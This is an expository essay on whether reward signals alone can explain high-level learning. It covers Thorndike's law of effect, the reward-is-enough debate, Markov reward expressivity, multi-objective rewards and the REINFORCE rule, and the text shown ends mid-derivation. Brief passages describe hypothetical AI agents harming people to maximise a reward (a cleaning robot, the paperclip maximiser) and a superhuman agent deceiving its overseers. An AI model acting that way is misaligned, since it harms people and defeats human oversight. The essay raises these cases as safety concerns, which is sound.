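# Can reward signals alone explain high-level learning, and what else does learning need?

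## The question and its terms

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries things, receives a reward signal that indicates how well they turned out, and comes to do more of what turned out well. Psychologists used the idea to explain how animals acquire new behaviour long before computer scientists built programs on it, and the two fields still share much of their vocabulary. Reward can plainly teach a rat to press a lever, but people have long disputed whether it also explains reasoning, planning and language in animals or machines, partly because they use the same words for different things.

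### Agent, reward and value

The standard description separates an agent, which is the learner, from an environment, which is everything else. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment responds with the next observation. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) counts only the decision-maker as the agent, so a squirrel's brain is the agent, and its legs, jaws and stomach are part of the environment.

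The agent also receives a reward, a single number that measures how well things are going but does not include the right answer. A teacher who corrects a pupil's sum gives the pupil the right answer, whereas a pupil who receives only a mark of 4 out of 10 still has to work it out. Computer scientists call learning from corrected examples supervised learning, to distinguish it from learning by reward.

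Each reward measures one moment. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Where the future is long or endless, later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 to the return. Silver and colleagues also allow the return to be a plain sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps, or the average reward per step.

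A policy is the agent's rule, usually a set of probabilities, for choosing an action in a situation. The value of a situation or an action is the return the agent expects from it. Reward and value can easily differ. When a thirsty animal takes a long walk to a well, each step has no reward but a high value, because it brings the animal closer to water. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value first among its practical pitfalls.

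### The law of effect

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who shut cats in cages he called puzzle boxes, developed the first general theory of how reward changes behaviour. Food lay in view outside, and a cat could get out by pushing a door aside, pressing a lever or pulling a string. Some boxes required several of these actions in a row. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2017) describes how a cat at first clawed, bit and squeezed at everything until it hit on the right movement by luck. Over repeated trials, the useless movements gradually disappeared and the cat got out faster.

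In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) generalized the result into a law. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those that bring satisfaction at once or soon after become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely when it recurs, while those that bring discomfort become less firmly connected and less likely. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. In the newer vocabulary, the law describes a change of policy. If a cat claws at the bars six times in ten, tries to squeeze through them three times and presses the lever once, a meal straight after the lever press makes pressing the lever more likely and the other responses less likely.

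Thorndike qualified the law of effect with the phrase "other things being equal", by which he meant how often the animal has made the response in that situation, how closely the satisfaction is tied to the response, and how readily the response connects with the situation. To illustrate delay, he imagined four boxes whose doors open one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after the cat turns a button. He expected that a cat would almost certainly never form the habit in the slowest box. He also proposed a second law, the law of exercise, which says that repetition strengthens a connection without any reward.

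An old objection holds that the law of effect is empty. If "satisfaction" means only whatever makes a response more likely, the law is true by definition. Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, discusses the charge that, without some link to pleasure or the easing of tension, the law means only that the results of a response somehow influence later responses, which cannot be seriously tested. Defining satisfaction independently of the learning it is meant to explain removes the circularity. Thorndike had defined it as a state of affairs that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain and keep. This definition works if the experimenter checks for such a state separately, for instance by confirming that a hungry cat approaches fish in an open room before using fish to train it in a box. The problem mostly does not arise for artificial agents, because a programmer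 can specify the reward before learning begins.

More than a century after it was proposed, the law of effect is still a foundation of behavioural science, but *Variability, stability, and the law of effect* (2026) separates two things that "strengthening" a behaviour might mean. Rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent, and it may also become less varied. The evidence for this loss of variety is mixed. Some studies suggest that fewer variants remain over time, while others suggest that even the dominant behaviour continually rises and falls in frequency.

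### High-level learning

Thorndike's cats learned single responses, such as pressing a particular lever in a particular box. High-level learning means acquiring something that applies more widely, such as a concept, a strategy or a habit of reasoning. A child who has the concept of a triangle can pick out triangles of any size, colour or material. A card player with a strategy can choose a move in an unfamiliar hand, and someone in the habit of checking sums by working backwards can check new ones. Much of the difficulty in explaining this kind of learning by reward alone is that the law of effect covers situations that recur, while what is learned must also apply to new ones.

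Thorndike believed that his laws could explain high-level learning. In his account, a child learns to say "triangle" to many figures that have three straight sides but differ in everything else, so the response becomes strongly tied to the three sides and only weakly tied to features such as red, large or wooden. He thought the same of inference, writing that "Rational connections are, in their causation, like any others". This is a reasonable explanation of how a child learns to name triangles, but extending it to finding a proof is a much larger step. Thorndike described how his laws might produce reasoning, but he gave no experiment in which they did.

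Behaviour that looks simple can also involve more than a single stamped-in response. Thorndike concluded that his cats pressed the lever whenever they were in the box, without understanding that pressing it would free them. Rats, at least, do sometimes learn what their responses bring. Blaisdell reports an experiment by Colwill and Rescorla in which rats learned to press a lever and to pull a chain, one for a sugar solution and the other for food pellets. The experimenters then paired one of the foods with a mild toxin. Afterwards the rats made the response that had earned that food less often, but the poisoning did not reduce the other response.

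A simple connection between box and lever would not produce this result, because the poisoning did not change the history of rewards for pressing. The rats must have stored which action led to which food. In most such studies, the effect depends on the rat tasting the spoiled food again, so this knowledge is not always enough on its own to change behaviour. Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed, and call behaviour habitual when it continues regardless of its outcome's current value. A goal-directed lever press is much simpler than a concept or a strategy, but it involves knowledge of a consequence. Under Thorndike's law, read literally, reward strengthens the response without giving the animal that knowledge.

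### Four meanings of "enough"

When someone claims that reward is enough, they may mean at least four things:

1. The goals claim: any goal can take the form of a reward, so that pursuing the goal and maximising the reward come to the same thing.
2. The abilities claim: abilities such as perception, memory and language arise because they help their owner to get reward.
3. The signal claim: reward is the only teaching signal that a learner needs. It can do without corrected examples, and without a separate signal for wrong predictions about what it will see next.
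4. The mechanism claim: a simple rule that makes rewarded behaviour more likely is the only machinery that a learner needs.

The claim about goals is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, examine a wording in which all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of one number that the agent receives. They look for the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold, and do not expect a simple yes or no. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list the hypothesis as one of their field's dogmas. Even if it holds without exception, it concerns how goals can be written down and implies nothing about how any creature learns.

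The abilities claim is the reward-is-enough hypothesis of Silver and colleagues, who include Sutton and who caution in a footnote against confusing the two hypotheses. This one concerns why abilities exist. For example, a squirrel remembers where it buried its nuts because remembering gets it fed. The hypothesis doesn't address how the squirrel acquired that memory, and Silver and colleagues call it agnostic about the nature of the agent. They also conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error in a rich environment would develop such abilities, but they don't guarantee how much experience this would take.

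*Reward Is Enough* does not make the signal claim. It allows that an effective agent may use additional signals from its experience, such as predictions of its next observations, as long as these help it to gain reward later. Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI, goes further and rejects the signal claim for brains. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, he argues that several brain systems that help to calculate reward, including the amygdala, seem to have their own training signals, different from the main reward signal. One can accept his anatomy and still keep the abilities claim, since the extra signals might exist because animals that had them did better.

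Thorndike comes closest to the mechanism claim. He wrote that the laws of exercise and effect "account for all learning", but exercise works without reward, so strictly speaking even he stops short of the claim. Anyone who holds the mechanism claim must also hold the signal claim, because a rule that runs on reward alone has no other signal to learn from. The signal claim does not imply the mechanism claim, because a program might take reward as its only teaching signal and still contain a large memory and a planner that looks many moves ahead.

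The term "reinforcement learning" is similarly ambiguous. *We need a field of reward function design* offers one explanation of the controversy, that people disagree about how broadly to define the term. The brain does not do reinforcement learning if the term covers only the algorithms that computer scientists now put under that label, but it does if the term covers anything with properties like the law of effect. The same discussion summarises an objection from the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh that "reward" suggests something in the environment, whereas the brain builds the signal from its own internal states. Counting the body as part of the environment answers part of this objection, but it works less well when the brain contains both the machinery that computes the reward and the machinery that learns from it.

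### Three supporting jobs

A rule that strengthens rewarded behaviour cannot do much by itself. The learner also has to produce some behaviour to reward, connect the reward with the right part of it, and apply what it learned in the right situations.

Candidate generation is the process that produces the actions, plans or answers on which reward then acts. Reward cannot strengthen a response that never occurs. Thorndike insisted that needing a response does not help an animal create it. The animal responds to a difficulty in the ways that its inherited and acquired nature has attached to difficulties of that kind, and relief then selects one of these responses. A suitable response may be rare, as in Thorndike's example of a child who babbles thirty one-syllable sounds. By chance, the sound most like a syllable the child has just heard comes up one time in thirty, and the combination most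 like a two-syllable word comes up one time in nine hundred.

Salience is the weight a learner gives to a feature or step when deciding what led to a reward. Thorndike gives the example of a cat that happens to push a button around with its nose while mainly clawing at an opening. Pushing the button is the successful response, but because the cat is attending to its clawing, it forms the habit less easily than if it had been attending to its nose. He observed that the successful response is usually only part of what the animal is doing at the time.

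Generalisation is the effect of learning in one case on behaviour in cases new to the learner. Thorndike called it assimilation or analogy, meaning that an animal may respond to a new situation as it already does to one much like it. But any two situations are alike in some respects and different in others, and the law of effect does not specify which respects count.

Thorndike claims that two laws explain all learning, but his own account also includes instinct, attention and analogy. He avoids an outright contradiction by treating these three as conditions under which the laws operate, which leaves the conditions to explain a great deal of the learning. A defender of the mechanism claim would have to show that the three contribute little to learning, or that a reward-driven rule can itself learn to do what they do.

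### A lock with four dials

Suppose a lock has four dials, each with ten settings, and only one of the 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible codes opens it. A learner tries a code and gets a reward of 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it doesn't. A code with three correct settings feels the same as a code with none. The learner is the agent, the lock is the environment, trying a code is an action, and the policy gives the probability of trying each code next. The lock is a useful example because, unlike most tasks, it gives no sign of progress along the way, so any help the learner has must come from somewhere else.

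The goals claim is trivially true of the lock, because a single number can represent the whole goal. But knowing this doesn't help the learner find the code.

The learner must first generate candidate codes, because there is no success to strengthen until it tries the right one. Learning therefore depends on how the learner generates them. It might draw codes at random, perhaps repeating some, or work through them in order. It might also start with birthdays because it knows something about the people who set locks.

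Salience causes trouble both before and after the lock opens. A failure does not show which dial was wrong, so the learner cannot keep the good settings and change the rest. When the lock opens, the learner has just chosen four digits, but it may also have turned the left-hand dial first, held the lock in one hand and pulled hard. All of these actions came just before the reward. A person would credit the digits because they already know about locks, and they could not have learned this from one opening.

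Generalising becomes a problem when the learner meets a second lock with a different code. The old code no longer works, however strongly reward reinforced it. More abstract lessons might still help: that there is a code to find, that trying codes in order avoids repeats, or that owners like dates. But if the first code was 1-9-8-4, the reward of 1 for opening that lock fits "owners like dates" and "always try 1-9-8-4" equally well.

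## Reward as the objective

According to the abilities claim, perception, memory, language and other abilities arise because they help an agent get reward. This sounds implausible at first, because reward is a single number and the abilities have little in common. Silver and colleagues answer that the variety comes from the environment in which the agent has to earn its reward.

### A simple reward in a complicated world

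A squirrel whose only goal is to keep its hunger down still needs many abilities, because a wood is a complicated environment. It has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them on branches or loose soil, choose where to bury them and find them again. If other squirrels steal, it also helps to mislead them about where the store is. Perception, motor control, planning, memory and some social intelligence all serve this one simple goal, and a squirrel that lacked any of them would presumably go hungrier. Different rewards in different environments would also account for differences between species, such as echolocation in bats and tool use in chimpanzees.

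The argument hardly depends on which reward one picks, since maximising even a simple reward might require skills it was not chosen to teach. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives +1 each time it collects a round pebble. It only needs to recognise and grasp pebbles to collect a few, but to collect as many as possible it might have to travel to beaches, learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, quarry and shape stone, and perhaps found a company.

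The hypothesis is that an agent acquires abilities as by-products of pursuing some other practical goal, and it does not depend on a particular reward. This distinguishes it from the trivial claim that a designer can induce almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, for instance by rewarding an agent for every grammatical sentence.

Explaining abilities by the reward they help gain is appealing for two reasons. First, it explains why an animal would have an ability, as well as what the ability is. For example, training a program to tell crocodiles from logs only describes the ability, while the danger of being eaten explains why an animal would have it. Second, abilities that develop in service of one goal already work together, whereas engineers who build them separately have to find a way to combine them.

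Computer Go researchers split the game into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, gave each part its own objective, and then struggled to combine the parts. DeepMind's program AlphaZero had one objective, with a reward of 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It found new openings, made surprising shapes that suited the whole board, and played safe when it was ahead. The same method produced different skills in chess and in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver and colleagues conclude that winning was enough to drive all these abilities in a simple environment, and that richer environments could yield many more.

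AlphaZero is good evidence that one sparse reward can organise many skills, but its designers gave it the rules of each game and a procedure for searching ahead. Board games also have fixed rules and a clear result, and a computer can quickly play them many times. Silver and colleagues themselves describe their examples as far narrower than the environments that animals face.

### What the hypothesis leaves room for

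They concede more than their title suggests. They give no guarantee of sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level. They say that how fast and how far learning proceeds will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the learner's inductive biases, the preferences that make it favour one explanation over others that fit its experience equally well. They also accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. The lock with four dials, scaled up to forty, would be a fair example.

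Agents can also need innate knowledge. A newborn gazelle cannot learn by trial and error to run from a lion, so it must be born knowing to do so. Evolution supplies such knowledge in animals, and designers can supply it in machines. Silver and colleagues expect learned knowledge to matter more as environments become richer and lives longer, because no creature could be born with everything it might need to know. A human child, for example, may grow up among polar bears or lions, and its brain has limited capacity.

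The last concession, that an agent may also use "additional experiential signals", addresses the concern that a reward carries little information. Besides planning with its predictions, the agent may learn which situations tend to precede reward and treat reaching one as a good sign, or it may watch how other agents behave.

With these concessions, the hypothesis is compatible with an agent that gets most of its knowledge from its ancestors, its designers or its own predictions. The knowledge has to serve the goal of maximizing reward, which is a much weaker requirement than that the agent learned it from reward.

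### Why not prediction or imitation?

Silver and colleagues argue that an agent needs reward even if it can learn much from other signals, because an agent that only predicts may understand its surroundings very well and still have no basis for choosing an action. For example, someone who knows for certain that it will rain at noon cannot decide from this alone whether to go out then, because the decision also depends on whether they mind getting wet.

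Imitation mostly supplies actions that somebody has already taken. An agent that learns from human examples may struggle with goals that humans don't have, or in places where no human has acted. In "Reward Is Enough", Silver and colleagues give the example of a huge record of squirrels gathering nuts, which is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. They expect an imitator to generalise beyond its examples, but imperfectly, whereas an agent that acts for itself can find the gaps in its knowledge and fill them.

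They treat language in the same way. Programs trained to predict text had already achieved what they call significant success by 2021. But people also use language to get things done, as when a salesperson adjusts a pitch to the customer. And a new disease may require explanations that no existing text contains.

The point about choice seems right but modest. A predictor needs a way to rank outcomes before it can act on its predictions, and reward is one way to rank them. That doesn't mean reward must teach the agent much of what it knows. The argument against imitation depends on how far learners can go beyond the examples they imitate, which only experiments can settle.

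### Why an ability is useful, and how a learner gets it

The hypothesis could be right about why a squirrel has a memory without explaining how the squirrel acquired it. Similarly, birds have wings because flying helps them survive, but understanding how a wing grows inside an egg requires studying embryos.

Silver and colleagues themselves distinguish the reinforcement learning problem from the methods for solving it. In a footnote, they compare the term "reinforcement learning" to "mountain climbing", which can mean the problem of getting up a mountain, the ropes and pitons that climbers use, or the pastime as a whole. Their hypothesis is about the problem, and they offer only a conjecture about methods. To support the conjecture, they argue that an agent that can keep adjusting its behaviour to improve its total reward must eventually develop any ability that its environment repeatedly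 calls for.

The reward an ability brings does not by itself explain how an animal acquires it. A squirrel that eats every nut on the spot would have more food in winter if it buried some and remembered where. But it loses food if it buries nuts and forgets where they are, and a better memory for places brings it no extra nuts if it buries none. A squirrel that changes one thing at a time, and keeps only changes that bring more food, may therefore never acquire either habit. Real squirrels evidently acquired both, perhaps because a memory for places was already useful for something else.

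The hypothesis also risks the circularity that Meehl discussed in connection with the law of effect. Someone who chooses the reward after seeing the behaviour can describe any behaviour as maximising something. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires fixing the reward first and then observing which abilities follow. AlphaZero meets this requirement, since its programmers fixed the reward before training. The squirrel example is looser, because Silver and colleagues propose hunger as its reward but add that survival time, pain or reproductive success would have produced similar abilities.

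The argument gives a good reason why abilities would be useful, but the evidence that reward can produce them comes mainly from games and a few robotic tasks.

### Glukhov's objections

Vacslav Glukhov, an AI researcher at JPMorgan Chase, disputes almost every part of the hypothesis in a paper that shares its short title, *Reward Is Not Enough*, with Byrnes's essay. He begins with another of Silver and colleagues' examples, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. They suppose that the robot would have to recognise utensils, remember where they are and even encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov points out that it could keep the kitchen cleaner by destroying the utensils, the pets, the children and the parents. Its designer would have to build in prohibitions beforehand, because nobody can let a robot learn by trial and error that it must not kill. Those prohibitions would come from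 human intelligence, not from the reward for cleanliness.

This example partly succeeds as an objection to the abilities claim. A robot capable of killing a whole household would need plenty of perception and planning, so the example combines great ability with a badly chosen reward. But the agent needs only the abilities that its easiest route to reward requires. A robot that locks everyone out of the kitchen will keep it spotless without understanding any conversation.

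Glukhov then discusses people who do not seem to maximise anything. The typical innovator can expect little or no gain, since most of the benefit goes to the rest of society, and many criminals would earn more over a lifetime by lawful work. A defender can reply that the relevant reward is an internal signal in the brain, not money, and that excitement or the respect of friends might raise it. And a learner with few attempts and poor information will often settle on a bad policy, even if reward drives all of its learning. This reply is fair, but as Glukhov says, once "calling" and "fulfillment" count as rewards, someone has to explain why so few people feel them. Inventing a new reward for each puzzling choice makes the claim untestable.

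Glukhov also sees the hypothesis as a revival of behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by stimuli and reinforcement and gave inner processes at most a secondary role. Silver and colleagues had tried to pre-empt this comparison by noting that their agent may build and use an internal state. Glukhov replies that even radical behaviourists allowed for inner states. But according to the account he quotes, behaviourism declined because its followers tried to explain behaviour without reference to inner mental activity, and people who build reinforcement learning agents can give those agents memories, models and plans. The comparison is a stronger objection to the mechanism claim, which excludes such components.

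The same freedom weakens his point about foresight. He borrows an old comparison between the bee and the architect, who builds the structure in the mind before building it in wax. He doubts that an agent trained on past rewards can select a future unlike anything it has experienced. Some reinforcement learning agents only repeat what has worked, but others predict the results of their actions and choose the action with the best predicted reward, though they may well predict badly in unfamiliar situations.

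In Glukhov's view, perception involves trade-offs that no single reward can settle. A web-building spider sees rather poorly but is very sensitive to vibration. Better eyes might bring it more prey, but they take a lot of resources to maintain, and he argues that such benefits and drawbacks have no common unit. Defenders of reward have the better case here, because a total reward is well suited to weighing unlike things. If eyes use up food and also help to catch it, the spider's overall food supply determines whether they are worth having. A designer building a robot may have no such natural unit, and then has to set the relative weights by hand.

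Glukhov's most interesting example comes from coding theory. He calls block codes an invention, and claims that an agent trained to optimise a single reward could never re-create them. A simpler way to protect a message from noise is to send it several times. If each transmission fails with probability f, the chance of an error after N transmissions is roughly fᴺ, while the amount of data sent grows in proportion to N. Trial and error could find the best N. A block code instead adds to each block of data a short summary, such as a checksum, that lets the receiver detect damage and repair some of it. This takes far less extra data than repeating everything.

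If the agent can vary only N, he is plainly right. If it can vary the whole encoding method, it might try block codes, and reward would then favour them. It might also never try one, which is a serious problem for candidate generation but does not show that reward is the wrong objective.

On evolution, he observes that plants outweigh every other kind of organism and that humans and other higher primates bear few young at a time, so reproductive success hardly seems to drive life towards intelligence. But Silver and colleagues' argument requires only that intelligence be an advantage in some environments, which is consistent with plants such as grass doing well without it.

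Glukhov also doubts that reward explains literature or philosophy. He grants that a monkey may gain food by giving a false alarm, but going from false alarms to writing stories can do the storyteller serious harm. The natural reply is that an ability may arise because it brings rewards, and people may then use it in ways that bring none, much as hands that evolved for gripping can play the piano.

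Commitment is harder to explain by reward alone. People keep promises and stand by friends even when they would gain by doing otherwise. A defender of the reward view can reply that a reputation for reliability brings more reward in the long run, but this explains public promises better than ones nobody else knows about.

### Can one number state a goal?

All of this assumes that a goal can be expressed as a reward. That is easy to believe for hunger, but less obvious for a taxi that should be safe, punctual and economical all at once. Bowling and colleagues work out exactly which goals can be expressed this way.

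They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, a history being a sequence of observations and actions. Because actions can have uncertain results, the preferences also cover gambles, such as an even chance of history A or history B. Four of their axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

1. Completeness: for any two gambles, the goal ranks one above the other or ranks them equal.
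2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a chance of A is at least as good as the same chance of B, provided the alternative is the same in both gambles.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that meet these four conditions rank gambles by their average utility, where utility is a number u assigned to each history. A reward can then be defined as the change in utility at each step. If the history so far has a utility of 7 and the next step raises it to 9, the agent receives a reward of 2. But the right reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and no limited agent or observer can remember an endless past. Most reinforcement learning instead uses a Markov reward, which depends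 only on the current state and action.

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose the same step t comes before two different histories, A and B. The axiom requires that this shared beginning multiply the difference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that doesn't depend on what A and B are:

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

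Rearranging the equation shows that u(t then A) − γ(t)u(A) has the same value whichever history stands in place of A. That value depends on the step t alone, so one can call it the reward for the step, r(t), and write

u(t then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

This is the discounted sum from the previous section, except that the discount may vary from step to step. For example, if r(t) = 1 and γ(t) = 0.5, putting t before histories worth 10 and 4 makes them worth 6 and 3. The gap shrinks from 6 to 3, but the order stays the same.

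Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward, with some such discount, reproduces them. The reward hypothesis is therefore true of exactly the goals that satisfy the axioms. Bowling and colleagues distinguish stating a goal from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it, so people's well-known inconsistent choices don't prove that their goals are inconsistent. Still, some people's goals may be inconsistent too, or incomplete, as when someone values both justice and mercy but has no settled view of how they compare.

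### A task that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) looked for tasks that a Markov reward cannot express. They imagine a designer, Alice, who can convey a task to a learner, Bob, only through a reward. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths Bob might take. They prove that each of these three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

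A shorter account under the same title, by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a robot that must go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going. A reward that depends only on the robot's square and its move cannot take this into account.

The difficulty is easy to check in a smaller case. A robot passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each. Alice will accept left then right, or right then left, but not the same turn twice. Let the first room's rewards be a for left and b for right, and the second room's rewards be c for left and d for right, with any discount already included in c and d.

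| Route | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right | Yes | a + d |
| Right, left | Yes | b + c |
| Left, left | No | a + c |
| Right, right | No | b + d |

The totals for the two acceptable routes add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. Alice therefore cannot choose numbers that give both acceptable routes higher totals than both unacceptable ones.

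If the robot's state in the second room includes the turn it took in the first, Alice can give a reward of 1 for turning the other way. Bob still receives one number at a time. The example therefore shows a limit of rewards that ignore the past, and a designer can often overcome it by adding the relevant part of the past to the state. However, the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, and a learner that has to distinguish many of them needs far more experience.

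Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to a violation of their fifth axiom, because the better turn in the second room depends on the previous turn. They treat another of Abel and colleagues' examples differently. In that example, Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state lead to identical histories, so under Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal, no goal can distinguish between them.

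Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that whether a Markov reward can express a task depends on what "express" means. If the task is to follow one policy with a fixed action for each state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. They prefer a stricter standard, under which the reward must also rank the imperfect policies correctly. A learner in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so it matters which of two flawed policies the reward ranks higher.

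Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that determines whether a given task in a finite environment has a Markov reward and produces one if it does. But finding such a reward doesn't make the task learnable. They distinguish reward as the definition of a task from reward as a trail of "bread crumbs" that helps an agent learn it, and they focus on definition. The reward for the four-dial lock defines its task perfectly but gives the agent no guidance toward the solution.

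### One number or several

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) challenge the single-number reward more directly. They argue that an agent in the real world nearly always has several objectives, and that its reward should be a vector, a list with one number for each objective. Silver and colleagues had said that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, but weighted sums cannot pick out every sensible compromise.

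Suppose a robot nurse has two patients, and each patient's well-being at the end of the day is given a score. If the nurse spends the whole day with the first patient, the scores are (10, 0). If it spends the day with the second, they are (0, 10). If it divides its time between them, which is less efficient, they are (4, 4).

| Outcome | Equal weights (0.5, 0.5) | Unequal weights (0.6, 0.4) | Smaller score |
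|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| (0, 10) | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No other weights give the compromise, (4, 4), the highest total. With non-negative weights that add up to 1, its weighted total is always 4. One patient must have a weight of at least 0.5, so the day devoted to that patient has a weighted total of at least 5. Yet a nurse who wants neither patient to be neglected would choose (4, 4), and maximising the smaller score gives the same result.

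However, a weighted sum is only one of many ways to combine two scores into one number. The reward can instead be the smaller score. The robot then receives 0, 0 and 4 for the three outcomes, and an ordinary reward maximiser will choose (4, 4).

This reply works if the goal is that neither patient is neglected on any day. Suppose instead that the goal is to make the lower of the two patients' averages over many days as high as possible. A robot that tosses a fair coin each morning between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives both patients an average of 5, which is better than 4. No choice of rewards for the three kinds of day can make the coin toss the uniquely best policy, because its average reward lies halfway between the rewards for the two one-sided days and so cannot exceed both.

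Skalse and Abate prove this limit in general. When a goal ranks policies by their expected returns on several objectives, a Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the goal is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of those returns. It therefore cannot express the goal of maximising the smallest return, unless the same objective always has the smallest return.

The coin toss also breaks the independence axiom, because mixing two equally bad options produces a better one. Bowling and colleagues can therefore say that the preference isn't a goal in their sense, which protects the theorem but doesn't make the preference unreasonable. Many people would think it fairer to toss a coin for the last hospital bed than simply to give it to one of two equally ill patients. If they are right, some reasonable goals don't satisfy the axioms.

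The robot could also take turns between the patients, in which case the right choice today depends on what happened yesterday. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley explain in a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, that turning such a goal into one number requires someone outside the agent to keep a running total for each objective, give no reward until the end, and then give a single combined reward. The agent learns slowly from such rare rewards. To choose well along the way, it also needs the running totals as part of its state, so one might as well let it learn from the separate numbers.

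Vamplew and colleagues find support in biology. Evolution may have a single measure of success, but animals have separate drives for food, water, company and sex. For salt alone, the body has taste receptors, signals connected with eating, and detectors that monitor the blood. One brain region may compare food, water and other rewards on something like a common scale, but their relative values change with need, so food is worth more to a hungry animal.

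Shifting rates alone do not rule out a single reward. If the body counts as part of the environment, hunger can be part of the current state, and the reward for food can be larger when the animal is hungry. The separate training signals that Byrnes describes in the brain are harder to combine into one number, though they are more relevant to how animals learn than to what they aim at.

### Changing priorities

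Vectors have their clearest advantage when priorities change. Suppose the robot nurse has learned only the rewards 0, 0 and 4, and the second patient then becomes critically ill. The robot should now choose (0, 10), but its rewards don't distinguish that day from (10, 0), since both were worth 0. It has to learn again from a new reward, while a robot that had kept both scores could switch at once.

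Agents that learn from vectors of rewards can prepare policies for many priorities in advance, then present the choices to a person. They can also explain a decision by its trade-offs, for example that a detour added a few seconds and halved the risk of a collision. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that an agent with a single reward may keep its knowledge of how the world works when its reward changes, but it still needs many observations of the new reward before it can adapt.

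Agents that score each objective separately still have to combine the scores before they can act. They do this internally and can change how they do it, whereas an agent with a single reward receives a score that has already been combined. However, agents with separate scores need more computation, especially as the number of objectives grows, and researchers have spent much less time refining their methods than those for single rewards.

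Both sides claim to have the more general theory. Silver and colleagues treat problems with several objectives as special cases of maximising a single reward. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is also a special case, a vector of length one. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report that Sutton told them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". He has a point, since an agent must settle on one action whenever it acts. But the robot nurse needs the separate scores to choose differently when circumstances change.

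In their argument from safety, Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources to make paperclips. The more abilities an agent develops in pursuit of a simple reward, the more ways it has to pursue that reward in ways that harm people. They would add separate objectives such as safety and ethics, have people review and adjust the trade-offs, and make the agent defer to people or shut down safely when it is unsure which trade-off they want. They concede that this might not control a superhuman agent, which could deceive its overseers. Separate objectives also don't help with an objective that nobody thought to include, so a kitchen robot scored separately on cleanliness, speed and energy use would still have no reason to avoid harming a goldfish.

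## How a reward changes behaviour

One or more rewards define what an agent should aim for, but the agent also needs a rule for changing its behaviour in response to the rewards it receives. Most of reinforcement learning builds on two such rules. A policy-gradient rule makes an action more or less likely depending on the reward that followed it. Temporal-difference learning improves the agent's predictions of reward, which can then guide its actions. Both are simple enough to work through by hand, and neuroscientists have debated for about thirty years whether brains do something similar.

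### The policy-gradient rule

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a family of rules for neural networks that he called REINFORCE. In its plainest form the rule is:

change in parameters = learning rate × reward × gradient of log p(action taken)

The parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, and p is the probability the policy gave the action. The gradient is how fast the logarithm of p rises as each parameter increases. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

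Suppose a learner chooses between a red button and a blue one. It keeps a score for each button, and the scores are its parameters. They determine the probabilities as follows:

p(red) = e^(red score) / (e^(red score) + e^(blue score))

Both scores start at 0, so each button has a probability of 0.50. The gradient of log p(red) is 1 − p(red) = 0.5 with respect to the red score and −p(blue) = −0.5 with respect to the blue score. If the learner presses red and receives a reward of 1, the scores move to 0.5 and −0.5 at a learning rate of 1, and the probability of red rises to about 0.73. A second reward of 1 for red would raise it to about 0.82, while a reward of 0 would leave the scores unchanged.

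These figures depend on the policy's design. In Williams's own example, a unit has a single parameter that covers both options, and the same reward raises the probability from 0.50 to only about 0.62.

The logarithm is there to correct a bias. A learner sees only the results of actions it takes, and it takes its favourite actions most often, so they would collect more pushes than they deserve. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, which makes each push smaller for a common action and larger for a rare one. Averaged over the learner's choices, the pushes then come to

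Σ p × reward × (gradient of p) / p = Σ reward × (gradient of p)

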